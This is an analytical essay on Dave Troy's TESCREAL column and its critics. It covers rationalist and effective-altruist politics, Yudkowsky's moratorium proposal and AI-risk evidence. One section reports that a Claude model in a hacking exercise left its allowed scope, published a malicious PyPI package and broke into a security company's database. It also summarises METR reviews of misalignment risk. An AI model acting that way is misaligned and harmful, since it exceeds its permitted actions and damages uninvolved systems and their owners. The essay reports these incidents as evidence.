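# Dave Troy's account of TESCREAL and the tech right: criticisms and replies

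## What Troy argued in 2023 and who took it up

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements and schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined it in 2023. They thought the seven belonged together and jointly helped explain why technology companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. On 1 May that year, the American writer Dave Troy published *Understanding TESCREAL* in The Washington Spectator. He held the seven ideologies responsible for a rightward turn in Silicon Valley and tied them to the agenda of Vladimir Putin's Russia.

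Troy is an investigative journalist and former technology entrepreneur. He writes a monthly column called The Wide Angle for The Washington Spectator, hosts the podcast Dave Troy Presents, and owns and edits America 2.0, an online publication about democracy. Few critics have answered him by name. The effective altruist blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog has given the fullest reply. Most other critics criticize the acronym TESCREAL or Gebru and Torres.

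### Where the acronym came from

Gebru became widely known in 2020, when she said that Google had fired her over a paper on bias in AI. Torres had spent about a decade in the movements that TESCREAL names before turning against them. In 2023 the two were drafting a paper on the ideas behind the race to AGI, and they kept having to write out the same string of long words. Torres came up with the acronym to keep the prose readable, and its letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared over three and a half decades. Torres tells the story in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig on 15 June 2023.

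The journal First Monday published the finished paper only in April 2024. When Troy wrote, then, he had no published paper to follow, and his glosses on the seven words are partly his own. In ordinary use they mean roughly this:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to redesign themselves, for much longer lives, sharper minds or even new senses.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s and devoted to perpetual progress and self-transformation. It has mostly dissolved into its successors.
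- Singularitarianism is the expectation of a "singularity", a point at which self-improving technology outruns human understanding.
- Cosmism looks forward to settling space and overcoming death, though Troy means a Russian tradition by the word and Gebru and Torres mean a recent English-language futurism.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to improve how people reason.
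- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Even opponents of the acronym agree with some of this. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, for example, Brennan defines transhumanism almost as Torres does and also gives echolocation as an example of a new sense.

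Troy's accounts of the last three are less sound. He treats the LessWrong community as an outgrowth of philosophical rationalism, the doctrine that reason is the source of knowledge, though the two have little in common beyond the name. He gives effective altruism one quick example about a blanket and a freezing person, declines to parse its reasoning, and compares it to Ayn Rand running a homeless services programme. He describes longtermism as a mixture of effective altruism and Russian cosmism, without citing a source. Torres doesn't include any Russian influence in longtermism's origins, and says it grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s, drawing on an older idea of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about vast numbers of future people living in computer simulations.

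### The argument, premise by premise

Troy wrote a short column for general readers and did not number his steps. Put in order, they run like this:

1. The seven ideologies overlap in their history, their ideas and their membership. (Gebru and Torres say this too.)
2. They are merging with right-leaning political movements. (Troy's own in 2023.)
3. Their followers reason that the end justifies the means, and this makes them authoritarian. (Torres makes a close cousin of this claim.)
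4. No empirical evidence supports the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. (Troy's own in this form.)
5. The bundle is integral to Eurasianism, a Russian doctrine opposed to the liberal West, and fits Putin's agenda. (Troy's own.)
6. Readers should therefore judge these ideologies by whether they undermine or strengthen liberal democracy, and should resist sweeping policies that alarm about AI inspires. (Troy's own.)

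Troy mostly asserts that the TESCREAL ideologies overlap, whereas Torres argues for it at length. Troy calls the bundle a "convergent Venn diagram" and mentions a few people who belong to more than one group, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in both effective altruism and longtermism. He also writes that because these ideologies attract contrarian young men, they tend to appear alongside the men's rights movement and the pick-up artist scene. He offers no survey or membership figures for this, and two movements can attract the same sort of person without having any members in common.

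The claim about a rightward turn depends largely on that widening and has little other support. The column describes Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as people whose worldviews are merging with the right, but it does not trace what either man did in politics. Torres's June 2023 account contains no claim of a rightward turn. In a later Truthdig article, *Go West, Weird Man*, Torres describes a movement that "supersedes the political spectrum", although both Torres and Gebru have since connected Donald Trump's second presidency with TESCREAL ideals.

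Under Troy's column, a reader who had worked in Silicon Valley for over two decades objected that its right-wing streak was older than the headline implied. The reader traced it to Stanford University and to the investor Peter Thiel, who was there before the Oxford longtermists had any influence. Troy agreed, and replied that the nuance had not fitted his word count. But the point is more than a nuance, because if the valley's right-wing politics had separate and earlier roots, the seven ideologies explain less of the rightward turn than the headline implies.

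Troy and Torres agree most closely on ends and means. Troy thinks the mindset that the ends justify the means follows from the belief that anyone who refuses the movement's urgent demands will extinguish billions of possible future beings. Torres gives the arithmetic behind such a belief in Truthdig, quoting a calculation by Bostrom that starts from 10^52 possible future lives and gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being right. If someone then lowers existential risk, the risk of losing that whole future, by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10^-20), multiplying the three numbers gives an expected gain of 10^30 lives. (Bostrom's own phrase, a hundred billion times a billion lives, comes to only 10^20.) Almost any harm to people now alive looks small next to either figure, and Torres asks "what exactly is off the table" for someone who accepts the calculation.

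A person could talk themselves into doing harm with a calculation like this, but there is less evidence that many followers do so. Both writers point to one influential man, Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone and has endorsed strikes on data centres to prevent it.

Troy's claim about evidence owes less to Torres than it seems to. Troy writes that alarm about AI originates in science fiction and depends on a "hierarchical and zero-sum view of intelligence", in which a smarter machine might decide to eliminate lesser minds. Torres is just as scornful of AI-safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to prevent it. But Torres criticizes their motives and priorities, and never argues in the Truthdig article that the catastrophe is a fantasy. Troy's standard of evidence is also hard to apply, because nobody had built a superintelligent machine by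 May 2023 and neither side could have had direct evidence of how one would behave.

This difference leads Torres and Troy to different politics. Torres sees a second danger in accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation, and expects them to leave "a trail of destruction". Troy's column does not mention them. It ends by warning that the biggest risk from AI at that moment was alarmists using fear as a "cudgel" to push through sweeping reforms. A reader who acted strictly on that warning would oppose much of the regulation that accelerationists oppose, which Gebru and Torres can hardly have intended.

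The people who coined "TESCREAL" treat eugenics as the root of the entire bundle, a much stronger claim than Troy makes. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, places that root in an Anglo-American tradition. Troy says only that some people see a resemblance between AI alarm and discredited ideas such as eugenics and race science, and that others reject the charge. So critics who attack the eugenics thesis are not responding to him.

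Only Troy relies on the Russian premise. He notes that the historian Marlène Laruelle opened her book on Russian nationalism with cosmism. He adds that Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino, took much from the cosmist Vladimir Vernadsky's idea of the "noosphere", a kind of global brain, and that another cosmist, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, deeply influenced Musk. Troy moves from these links to Eurasianism in a single sentence, just after conceding that bundling seven complex ideologies "might seem to be dangerously reductive". He answers that information warfare is splitting the world into Eurasian and Atlanticist camps, and that the seven clearly belong with the Eurasian one. His defence of the grouping therefore depends on the Russian claim, while Torres's does not.

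Troy also writes that he had "independently identified these overlaps over the last few years". The record partly supports him. In August 2022, about eight months before the column, he recorded Dave Troy Presents' *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022), whose keywords already listed Bostrom, Musk, LessWrong, effective altruism and Thiel together. He was thinking about the cluster before it had a name, but he was discussing it with Torres, one of the two people who would name it, so "independently" is a generous word for that part. It fits the Russian part much better, since he had written about Vaino and the noosphere in an earlier column and neither coiner had supplied that connection.

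### Who took it up

Torres mentioned the column within weeks, in the opening paragraph of the Truthdig article. That paragraph gives Troy's name and title in a list of places where the word had begun to appear, along with the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat, but Torres does not say whether Troy got it right.

The stronger sign of approval is a podcast episode Troy released on 14 June 2023, *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres*, a 95-minute conversation that shares its main title with his column. Its show notes present the guests as critics of "AI doomerism" who would explain where such ideas came from and how they connect to eugenics, both central subjects of Gebru and Torres's own work. Russia comes up in one line of the notes, where Troy writes of his own series that the acronym "ties into other topics that we have covered in this series", including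 Russian cosmism. The notes attribute no view on Russia to Gebru or Torres, and none of the episode's 14 keywords mentions Russia.

Show notes are thin evidence of what was said in 95 minutes, and Russia may well have come up. But the long account of the bundle that Torres published the next day never mentions Russia, and its example of a cosmist is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two people who coined TESCREAL were willing to talk with Troy, but there is no sign that they adopted his Russian premise.

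Journalists have mostly turned to the people who coined the acronym to explain it. Matthew Sheffield, who hosts the podcast Theory of Change, had Torres explain the seven letters one at a time, and the interview's chapter on cosmism is titled "space as destiny".

Gil Duran, a journalist, has worked with both Troy and Torres. He once helped run communications for Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris, as Depth Perception recounts, and in 2026 he published *The Nerd Reich*, a book on what he calls Silicon Valley fascism. In 2025 he was Troy's guest on Dave Troy Presents' *The Nerd Reich with Gil Duran*, where they discussed the network state, a libertarian plan to replace the American government with a web of small federated states that compete for citizens. The episode has chapter headings on Bitcoin, billionaires in local politics and "apocalyptic visions", but none on TESCREAL or Russia. When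 Duran made his own episode about the acronym, The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, he invited Torres and the pastor Otis Moss III. He and Troy clearly agree that part of the technology elite has become a threat to democracy. Their agreement supports the premise about right-wing politics, though Duran reached that view largely by examining the network state.

Neşe Devenot, a scholar of psychedelics, uses the acronym for a purpose that neither Troy nor its coiners had in mind. The University of Exeter's *Psychedelic Colloquium Archive* lists Devenot's November 2023 talk, "TESCREAL hallucinations", about how leaders in AI and in psychedelics justify rapid growth by promising to fix the world's problems. Devenot has also been a guest on Troy's podcast, *Dave Troy Presents*. Troy's keywords for that episode include Vernadsky and the noosphere, which reflect his interests more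 than Devenot's.

Jason Pack, an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the only person with an institutional platform who has clearly taken up the Russian claim. Pack had Troy on his own podcast, and RUSI advertises its episode *Could Project Russia Destroy the West?* as discussing how Russian cosmism and related ideas "intersect with Silicon Valley futurism" and are shaping the West, though most of the description concerns *Project Russia*, a set of books that RUSI presents as a manifesto of the Russian deep state. The companion recording on Dave Troy Presents, *Project Russia and the Future of Western Democracy with Jason Pack*, spends about nine minutes on cosmism, including a chapter on its influence on modern technology.

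Troy was still pursuing the theme in September 2025, when he was running a series in America 2.0 on whether the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who was interested in transhumanism and eugenics, had been part of a Russian war on the West. Pack's interest gives the Russian claim a wider audience but adds little to the case for it. The reading that RUSI recommends with the episode consists largely of Troy's own work, encyclopaedia entries and Laruelle's book on Russian nationalism, which Troy had already cited in 2023.

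## Whether AI-safety advocates and accelerationists belong in one group

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI because he expects it to kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants development to speed up, and thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths among the sick and hungry. Gebru and Torres count both men as TESCREALists, and several critics doubt that a label covering both is very useful.

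This complaint applies only partly to Troy. The two AI alarmists he names are Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, a researcher at MIT, and he never mentions Andreessen. But he groups people who want AI research stopped with Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity and was then leading AI projects at Google. He also writes that longtermists want to maximise machine intelligence throughout the universe, and a few paragraphs later he describes calls from the same circles to halt AI. A longtermist can hold both views, by hoping for machine minds eventually but fearing the ones that companies would build now. Troy doesn't explain this, and a reader of his column might not notice the apparent conflict.

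### The argument from made-up sets

Bentham's Bulldog begins *Against TESCREALISM* (2023) with an imaginary opponent of democracy who has no good argument against it. This person invents "Demotism", a family of ideologies based on rule by the people that includes democracy, fascism and communism, and argues that nobody should risk democracy because Demotism has killed a great many people. The blogger adds that some real opponents of democracy argue this way. An argument of this form could discredit anything, because anyone can make up a set that contains the thing they dislike along with some worse things.

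The blogger mostly objects to places in the column where Troy judges a movement by one person or one small group. Troy writes that, according to former members, some rationalist communities have shown signs of cultish behaviour and mind control. The post he links to is about Leverage Research, a group of about 20 people, and the blogger compares judging rationalists by it to condemning Sarah Lawrence College because a small cult once formed there. Troy also says that longtermism leads to a strong pro-natalist stance, citing Musk's worries about low birth rates. Musk has endorsed MacAskill's book, but that doesn't make his opinions representative of MacAskill's movement.

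The blogger is right about the birth rates. Troy was more careful about Leverage than the reply suggests, since he wrote only of "some" communities. But readers who didn't follow the link would not have known how small the example was.

The Demotism argument shows that an idea shouldn't be condemned for the other ideas it is grouped with, but not that every grouping is arbitrary. Democracy, fascism and communism make a poor group because they differ in what explains the killing. Democracies have elections that a government can lose and courts that can stop it. TESCREAL would be a better group if its members shared what the critics object to.

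*The Great Idolatry*, the opening essay of a series, gives the opponents of TESCREAL an acronym of their own, "R9PRESENTATIONALism", and traces their outlook back to Catholic polemics against Calvinism during the Reformation. The writer means this seriously, as a history of ideas, but it also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how easy it is to group people this way. Gebru and Torres would presumably not recognise themselves in the description, much as Bentham's Bulldog rejects the association with eugenics.

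### Torres's four reasons

Torres has defended the grouping in a Twitter thread, and Bentham's Bulldog answers the thread point by point. Troy also relies on the overlap between the movements, but the reasons discussed here are Torres's.

Torres thinks all seven movements came out of the eugenics tradition. The blogger instead traces effective altruism to MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer. The blogger considers none of the three a eugenicist and argues that, in any case, a movement isn't guilty of its predecessors' views. John Rawls, one of the last century's leading political philosophers, supported some eugenics, and people don't discard his whole theory of justice because of it.

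That is a good answer to guilt by descent, but a common origin can still be informative. Yudkowsky now wants AI stopped, but according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), he wrote in 2000 that the singularity would be a good thing and that people should help make it happen. Accelerationists believe something close to that now.

Torres's second reason is that the same people turn up in several of the movements. The blogger doesn't think this overlap justifies criticising them all together. Torres had criticised Luke Muehlhauser, one of the people in the thread, for once working for an organisation with funding from Peter Thiel. The blogger points out that by this logic a donation from Thiel would taint the Red Cross. Overlap is also much better evidence about Yudkowsky, who was a singularitarian before he founded LessWrong and so belonged to two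 of the movements in the acronym, than about Andreessen. The accelerationists' own movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), has no letter in the acronym. It arose partly to mock effective altruists' caution, but Torres includes it with the others because of what its followers hope for.

The case therefore depends heavily on the third reason, a shared "techno-utopian" worldview. *The Great Idolatry* also argues this, saying that without it the case consists only of an uninspiring genealogy and the observation that technology people like technology. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog disputes that the worldview is shared, citing Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both creating digital minds and colonising the universe. Many others, the blogger says, just want to help people and animals.

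Torres has since written, in an FAQ about the acronym, that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. This answers many of the counterexamples. But if holding the worldview is what makes someone a TESCREAList, then the claim that TESCREALists hold it is true by definition, and Torres can't use the label to draw conclusions about effective altruists in general.

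The fourth reason is the movements' influence on AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that Democratic politics influences AI too, and asks whether it should join the bundle. This is the weakest of the four replies, because Torres means something more specific. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start the company. Many of the OpenAI researchers who left to found its rival Anthropic had ties to effective altruism, and they raised money from backers connected with it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing down. Yudkowsky's warnings helped to start the race he wants to end,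 and a historian of that race would have to study the people worried about AI together with those eager to build it.

### Sharing a debate and sharing beliefs

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, concedes more to the TESCREAL label than Bentham's Bulldog does. In a 2024 Asterisk essay, Brennan says that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can quarrel only because they agree on a good deal: that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI is among the most important technologies shaping that future, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars.

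Brennan compares AI-safety advocates and accelerationists to Republicans and Democrats. To an American, the two parties seem to disagree about nearly everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want elected leaders, freedom to criticise those in power, and the same laws for everyone. You'd need a term like "liberal democracy" to explain American politics to the peasant. Brennan thinks "TESCREAL" can serve the same purpose for someone who comes across Yudkowsky or Andreessen without having heard of transhumanism.

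Brennan objects that Torres infers people's beliefs from the premises of the debate they take part in, and treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as holding them all. An effective altruist may believe that AI is dangerous and have no interest in transhumanism, just as two liberal democrats may vote differently.

Brennan's more recent comments suggest that the two groups have less in common. Brennan told Religion News Service in 2026 that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative "the same way the internet was", while many AI-safety advocates think it could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt to house immortal beings. If that's right, Andreessen doesn't hold one of the four shared premises, that the future will get very strange very quickly. Brennan still sees a resemblance between the groups, and compares them to Lutherans, who Brennan says hate other kinds of Lutherans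 most.

Torres also likes the family comparison and takes it further. In Torres's view, effective altruists and accelerationists both want a civilisation spread across many galaxies but differ on timing, since many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. Torres thinks even the best outcome of the AGI race would sideline and eliminate our species, and so sees both camps as leading to the same outcome. Brennan rejects this description of Yudkowsky, "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" Brennan has met, and thinks a person who moved into a computer with their memories and personality intact would have survived.

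Whether the two camps belong together therefore depends on the question. Yudkowsky and Andreessen are on the same side, against Torres, on whether people should want to merge with machines or be succeeded by them. They are opponents on whether a government should restrict AI this year, and there their difference over timing matters most, because Yudkowsky thinks that getting it wrong would kill everyone. Torres mostly asks the first kind of question. Troy's column ends with advice on the second kind, to resist sweeping AI policy, and a label that covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen is close to useless for that purpose.

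In November 2026 members of both camps signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build an AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include Tegmark and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Guillaume Verdon also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies him with e/acc under his pseudonym, Beff Jezos. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

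This doesn't show that the camps are one movement. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, and people can object to the same company for opposite reasons. The statement includes one complaint about weakened safety pledges and another about self-serving lobbying for regulation. It is more awkward for Troy's view that people like Tegmark believe the end justifies the means, because Tegmark is condemning a company for acting on a very similar belief.

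Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has a different objection to Gebru and Torres's account. He told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He also says few scholars have engaged seriously with it because Gebru and Torres tend to attack critics on social media. Torres replied that the concept is relatively new and increasingly used, that whether the account is "polemical" is a matter of opinion, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist.

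That answers Lazar's points about tone and uptake, but not the one about history. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies, and an account of why companies are building AGI has to explain their motives too. Some of them may want what Andreessen wants only because it is profitable.

### Troy's answer to the charge of reductiveness

Troy anticipated the objection to bundling and answered it with his claim about information warfare. He lists three splits, between Eurasian and Atlanticist spheres, traditionalist and "woke", and fiat and hard currency. Bentham's Bulldog takes Troy to mean that if other people are reductive, he can be too.

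Troy's answer fails because, even if propagandists are trying to sort everyone into two camps, it doesn't follow that the sorting is accurate or that the seven TESCREAL ideologies fall on the same side of it. To show that they do, Troy would have to take them one at a time and say where each stands on, for example, currency or tradition. Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide treaty on computing power doesn't obviously belong to either half of any of the three pairs. And if the sorting is a weapon of information warfare, a critic of that warfare has a reason to resist it.

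### What Yudkowsky proposed

According to Troy, Yudkowsky believes that "we should bomb data centers" to stop the advance of AI. Yudkowsky had made his proposal in Time on 29 March 2023, about a month before Troy's column. He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters and training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lower the cap as training methods improve, and track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing). Governments and militaries would not be exempt. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and fear war less than a breach of the moratorium.

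Troy mentions the bombing in Yudkowsky's proposal but omits the treaty it would enforce. Bentham's Bulldog corrects this but goes too far in accusing Troy of lying about Yudkowsky being "pro-terrorism". Troy never mentioned terrorism or suggested that Yudkowsky wanted private citizens to attack anything. The blogger also calls the proposal fairly standard enforcement of an international agreement, which understates how unusual it is. Treaties ordinarily bind only the countries that join them, and Yudkowsky's airstrike would hit a country that hadn't joined.

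Brennan has a better defence. Governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, but doesn't say how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force. The second point doesn't apply to Troy, since he doesn't want a moratorium.

The difference between state force and private violence became a practical matter in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old who had named Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky and Andreessen seemed to feel little kinship in their responses. Yudkowsky denounced the attack, insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed accelerationists, while Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

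### Whether the fears have evidence behind them

Troy also writes that alarm about AI originates in science fiction and has no empirical support. The first charge wouldn't matter much even if it were true, because an idea can start in a novel and be correct. Bentham's Bulldog finds the same mistake, judging an idea by its origin, in the argument from eugenics. Within weeks of the column, AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that specialists took the danger seriously, though they don't prove it is real.

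Troy's argument about empirical support was stronger in 2023 than it would be now. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each began as a hacking exercise, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models online.

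In the worst case, a model named Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

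The model kept writing in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the episode from various points with altered evidence, and found that making the systems look more real hardly changed what the model did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, but they found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Not all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test.

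This is evidence that a capable system may do real harm in pursuit of an ordinary task. That is only one step in the argument, and it isn't evidence that AI will wipe out humanity. It also fits badly with Troy's description of the fear, in which a superior machine might decide to get rid of lesser minds. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a puzzle and showed no contempt for anyone, which is much closer to what AI-safety advocates had been warning about.

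In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic said it was very unlikely that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) that nobody had noticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication of the review, though it asked for no redactions.

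That gives Troy some support, but only while the models remain limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research, again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Bentham's Bulldog overstates the case in the other direction by writing that the "instrumental convergence thesis" shows that nearly any goals a superintelligence could have would entail wiping out humanity. The thesis is only that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. A machine whose only goal was to compute as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to acquire more computing power and to avoid being switched off, and so would a machine whose goal was to cure malaria. Mythos 5's search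 for money and a phone number is a small example of this convergence.

The thesis leads to extinction only with several more premises. The machine's goal has to be open-ended, since computing a thousand digits of pi doesn't require the whole planet. The machine has to be able to overpower humanity, and removing people has to serve its goal better than bargaining with them or leaving them alone. It must also have no other goal that weighs against killing them. The phrase "nearly any goals" raises a further problem, because developers don't pick a system's goals at random from all the possible ones, and the thesis doesn't predict which goals their training will produce. The blogger is right that Troy never engages with this argument. But Andreessen could accept the whole thesis and still think the risk of extinction is low if he rejected any one of the other premises.

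## Whether these movements have turned to the right

Troy's headline links the seven ideologies to "Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn", which could mean several things. Most people in these movements might be right-wing. Or, even if most are not, some rich and powerful believers might have put their money and influence behind the right. Or the ideas themselves might lead people towards authoritarian rule, whichever party they vote for.

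Troy concedes in his opening lines that Silicon Valley has leaned Democratic by many measures, including the donations of big technology companies' employees, and he doesn't say that most members of these movements are right-wing. His evidence for a turn to the right is about powerful people, "prominent voices like Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried". Near the end he also claims that the movements' ideas "tend to advance an illiberal agenda". Bentham's Bulldog calls the headline absurd because effective altruists are mostly on the left, which is true but largely answers a claim Troy didn't make. Their politics still matter, because Troy also says these worldviews are "actively merging" with right-leaning movements, which would be odd if hardly any of their adherents were on the right.

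### How members describe their politics

The blogger's figure of 72% of effective altruists being on the left or centre left comes from Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of the movement, which had 2,513 responses and was four years old when the blogger used it. In the 2022 survey, which had 3,567 respondents, 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. In 2024, among 2,078 respondents, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, and another 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

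That is a small move away from the left, and few of the people who moved went far. The survey's organisers matched some respondents across the two years, including 574 who had placed themselves on the left, centre left or centre in 2022. By 2024, six had moved to the centre right, seven had become libertarians, and none had moved to the right. The most common change was from left to centre left. People choose whether to take the survey, so nobody knows how well it represents the movement, but the sample would have to be extraordinarily skewed to hide a right-wing majority.

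LessWrong readers are more mixed. When Troy wrote, the latest figures were in *2022 Survey Results*, which had only 186 respondents. Libertarians were the largest group at 33.9%, ahead of liberals at 27.3% and social democrats at 16.4%. Even if every libertarian counts as right-wing, the left was larger. In the 2024 survey, which 279 people took, liberals led with 36.4% and libertarians had fallen to 27.5%. Conservatives made up 5%, and three people chose "reactionary". LessWrong ran another census in December 2025, but the site's index of such polls, *Surveys*, listed no results from it as of June 2026.

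Some rationalists think labels like these miss a real change. The LessWrong user jenn describes a small but noticeable shift to the right: more links to right-wing writers such as Richard Hanania, more sympathy for free markets, and an interest in birth rates that has made abortion and gay rights seem open to debate again. Jenn attributes the shift to the community attracting people who are unusually irritated when the wider culture endorses a bad argument. Around 2010 those arguments came from conservative Christians, and later from social justice activists. Other users replied that the share of liberals in the surveys had stayed about the same, and that LessWrong had discussed right-wing writers from its early years. One thought the community had become more hostile to the left without wanting to join the right.

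Both sides of that exchange could be correct, since people can change what they read and argue about without changing the political label they choose for themselves. But even jenn calls rationalists very progressive. There is less evidence about the other movements in the acronym, and Bentham's Bulldog offers only a personal impression that their members mostly vote Democratic.

### Bankman-Fried, Musk, Thiel and Andreessen

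Bankman-Fried is a poor example of a turn to the right, though the reason Bentham's Bulldog gives isn't quite right. The blogger points out that Bankman-Fried gave millions of dollars to Democrats and called himself left of centre. His publicly known gifts did go mostly to Democrats, but Fortune (2022) reported that another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, had spent about $20 million supporting Republicans in the same election cycle.

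In an interview released in November 2022, Bankman-Fried said that he had given about the same amount to each party. "All my Republican donations were dark," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022), meaning that he had used channels that don't disclose their donors. Mendoza (2022) reports in *SBF says he secretly donated to Republicans as much as Democrats* that he also claimed to be the third-biggest Republican donor that year, and said he kept the donations secret because liberal reporters would be outraged.

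Bankman-Fried isn't a reliable witness about his own money, but prosecutors made a similar claim. In an indictment that Fortune (2023) described in February, they accused him of using FTX customers' deposits to steer tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties. All this was public before Troy's column and the blogger's reply, and neither mentions the Republican money. That money looks more like part of an attempt to buy goodwill for cryptocurrency from both parties than a conversion to the right. The Silicon Valley veteran who commented under Troy's column made the same point about companies that give to Democrats, and took their donations as a sign that they want influence rather than that they hold progressive beliefs.

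Troy was much closer to right about Musk. In 2023 Bentham's Bulldog described Musk as "a centrist who is currently voting for Republicans", but Musk backed Trump in 2024 and then ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and spending, until May 2025. Interviewed by Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres cites Musk's role at DOGE and Vice President JD Vance's ties to Thiel as reasons to take TESCREAL seriously. Vance has described Thiel as a mentor. Andreessen also supported Trump in 2024.

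Some very powerful people who hold ideas from the TESCREAL bundle backed the right, and more openly than they had when Troy wrote, but it is harder to show that the ideas led them to do so. Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", but he has attributed his politics largely to his dislike of what he calls the "woke mind virus". Thiel was a libertarian before effective altruism existed and supported Trump in 2016, so he hardly moved to the right. He was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, but by 2025 he was calling Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

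The people who moved right were mostly accelerationists or people close to them. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and largest funder of effective altruism, has been a major donor to Democrats. Troy correctly expected a turn to the right, but he mostly named the wrong people and left the accelerationists out of his column.

### Whether the ideas favour authoritarian rule

Troy calls the ideas authoritarian because he thinks their followers let the end justify the means. Torres makes a similar charge at greater length, and Brennan was answering Torres, not Troy.

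Brennan's answer is mainly that Torres objects to things every social movement does, such as taking part in governments and the United Nations, raising money, advising people on how to talk to journalists, and avoiding needless controversy. Torres also cites some alarming thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of such cases, and that moral philosophers mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom.

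Effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of those conclusions, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. They call holding back "getting off the crazy train". Someone who seems to have proved that a genocide is justified, because it has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, should conclude that the proof probably contains a mistake. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI don't generally rely on tiny probabilities. They think the danger is large and near, so they don't need a calculation about 10^52 future lives to want to do something about it.

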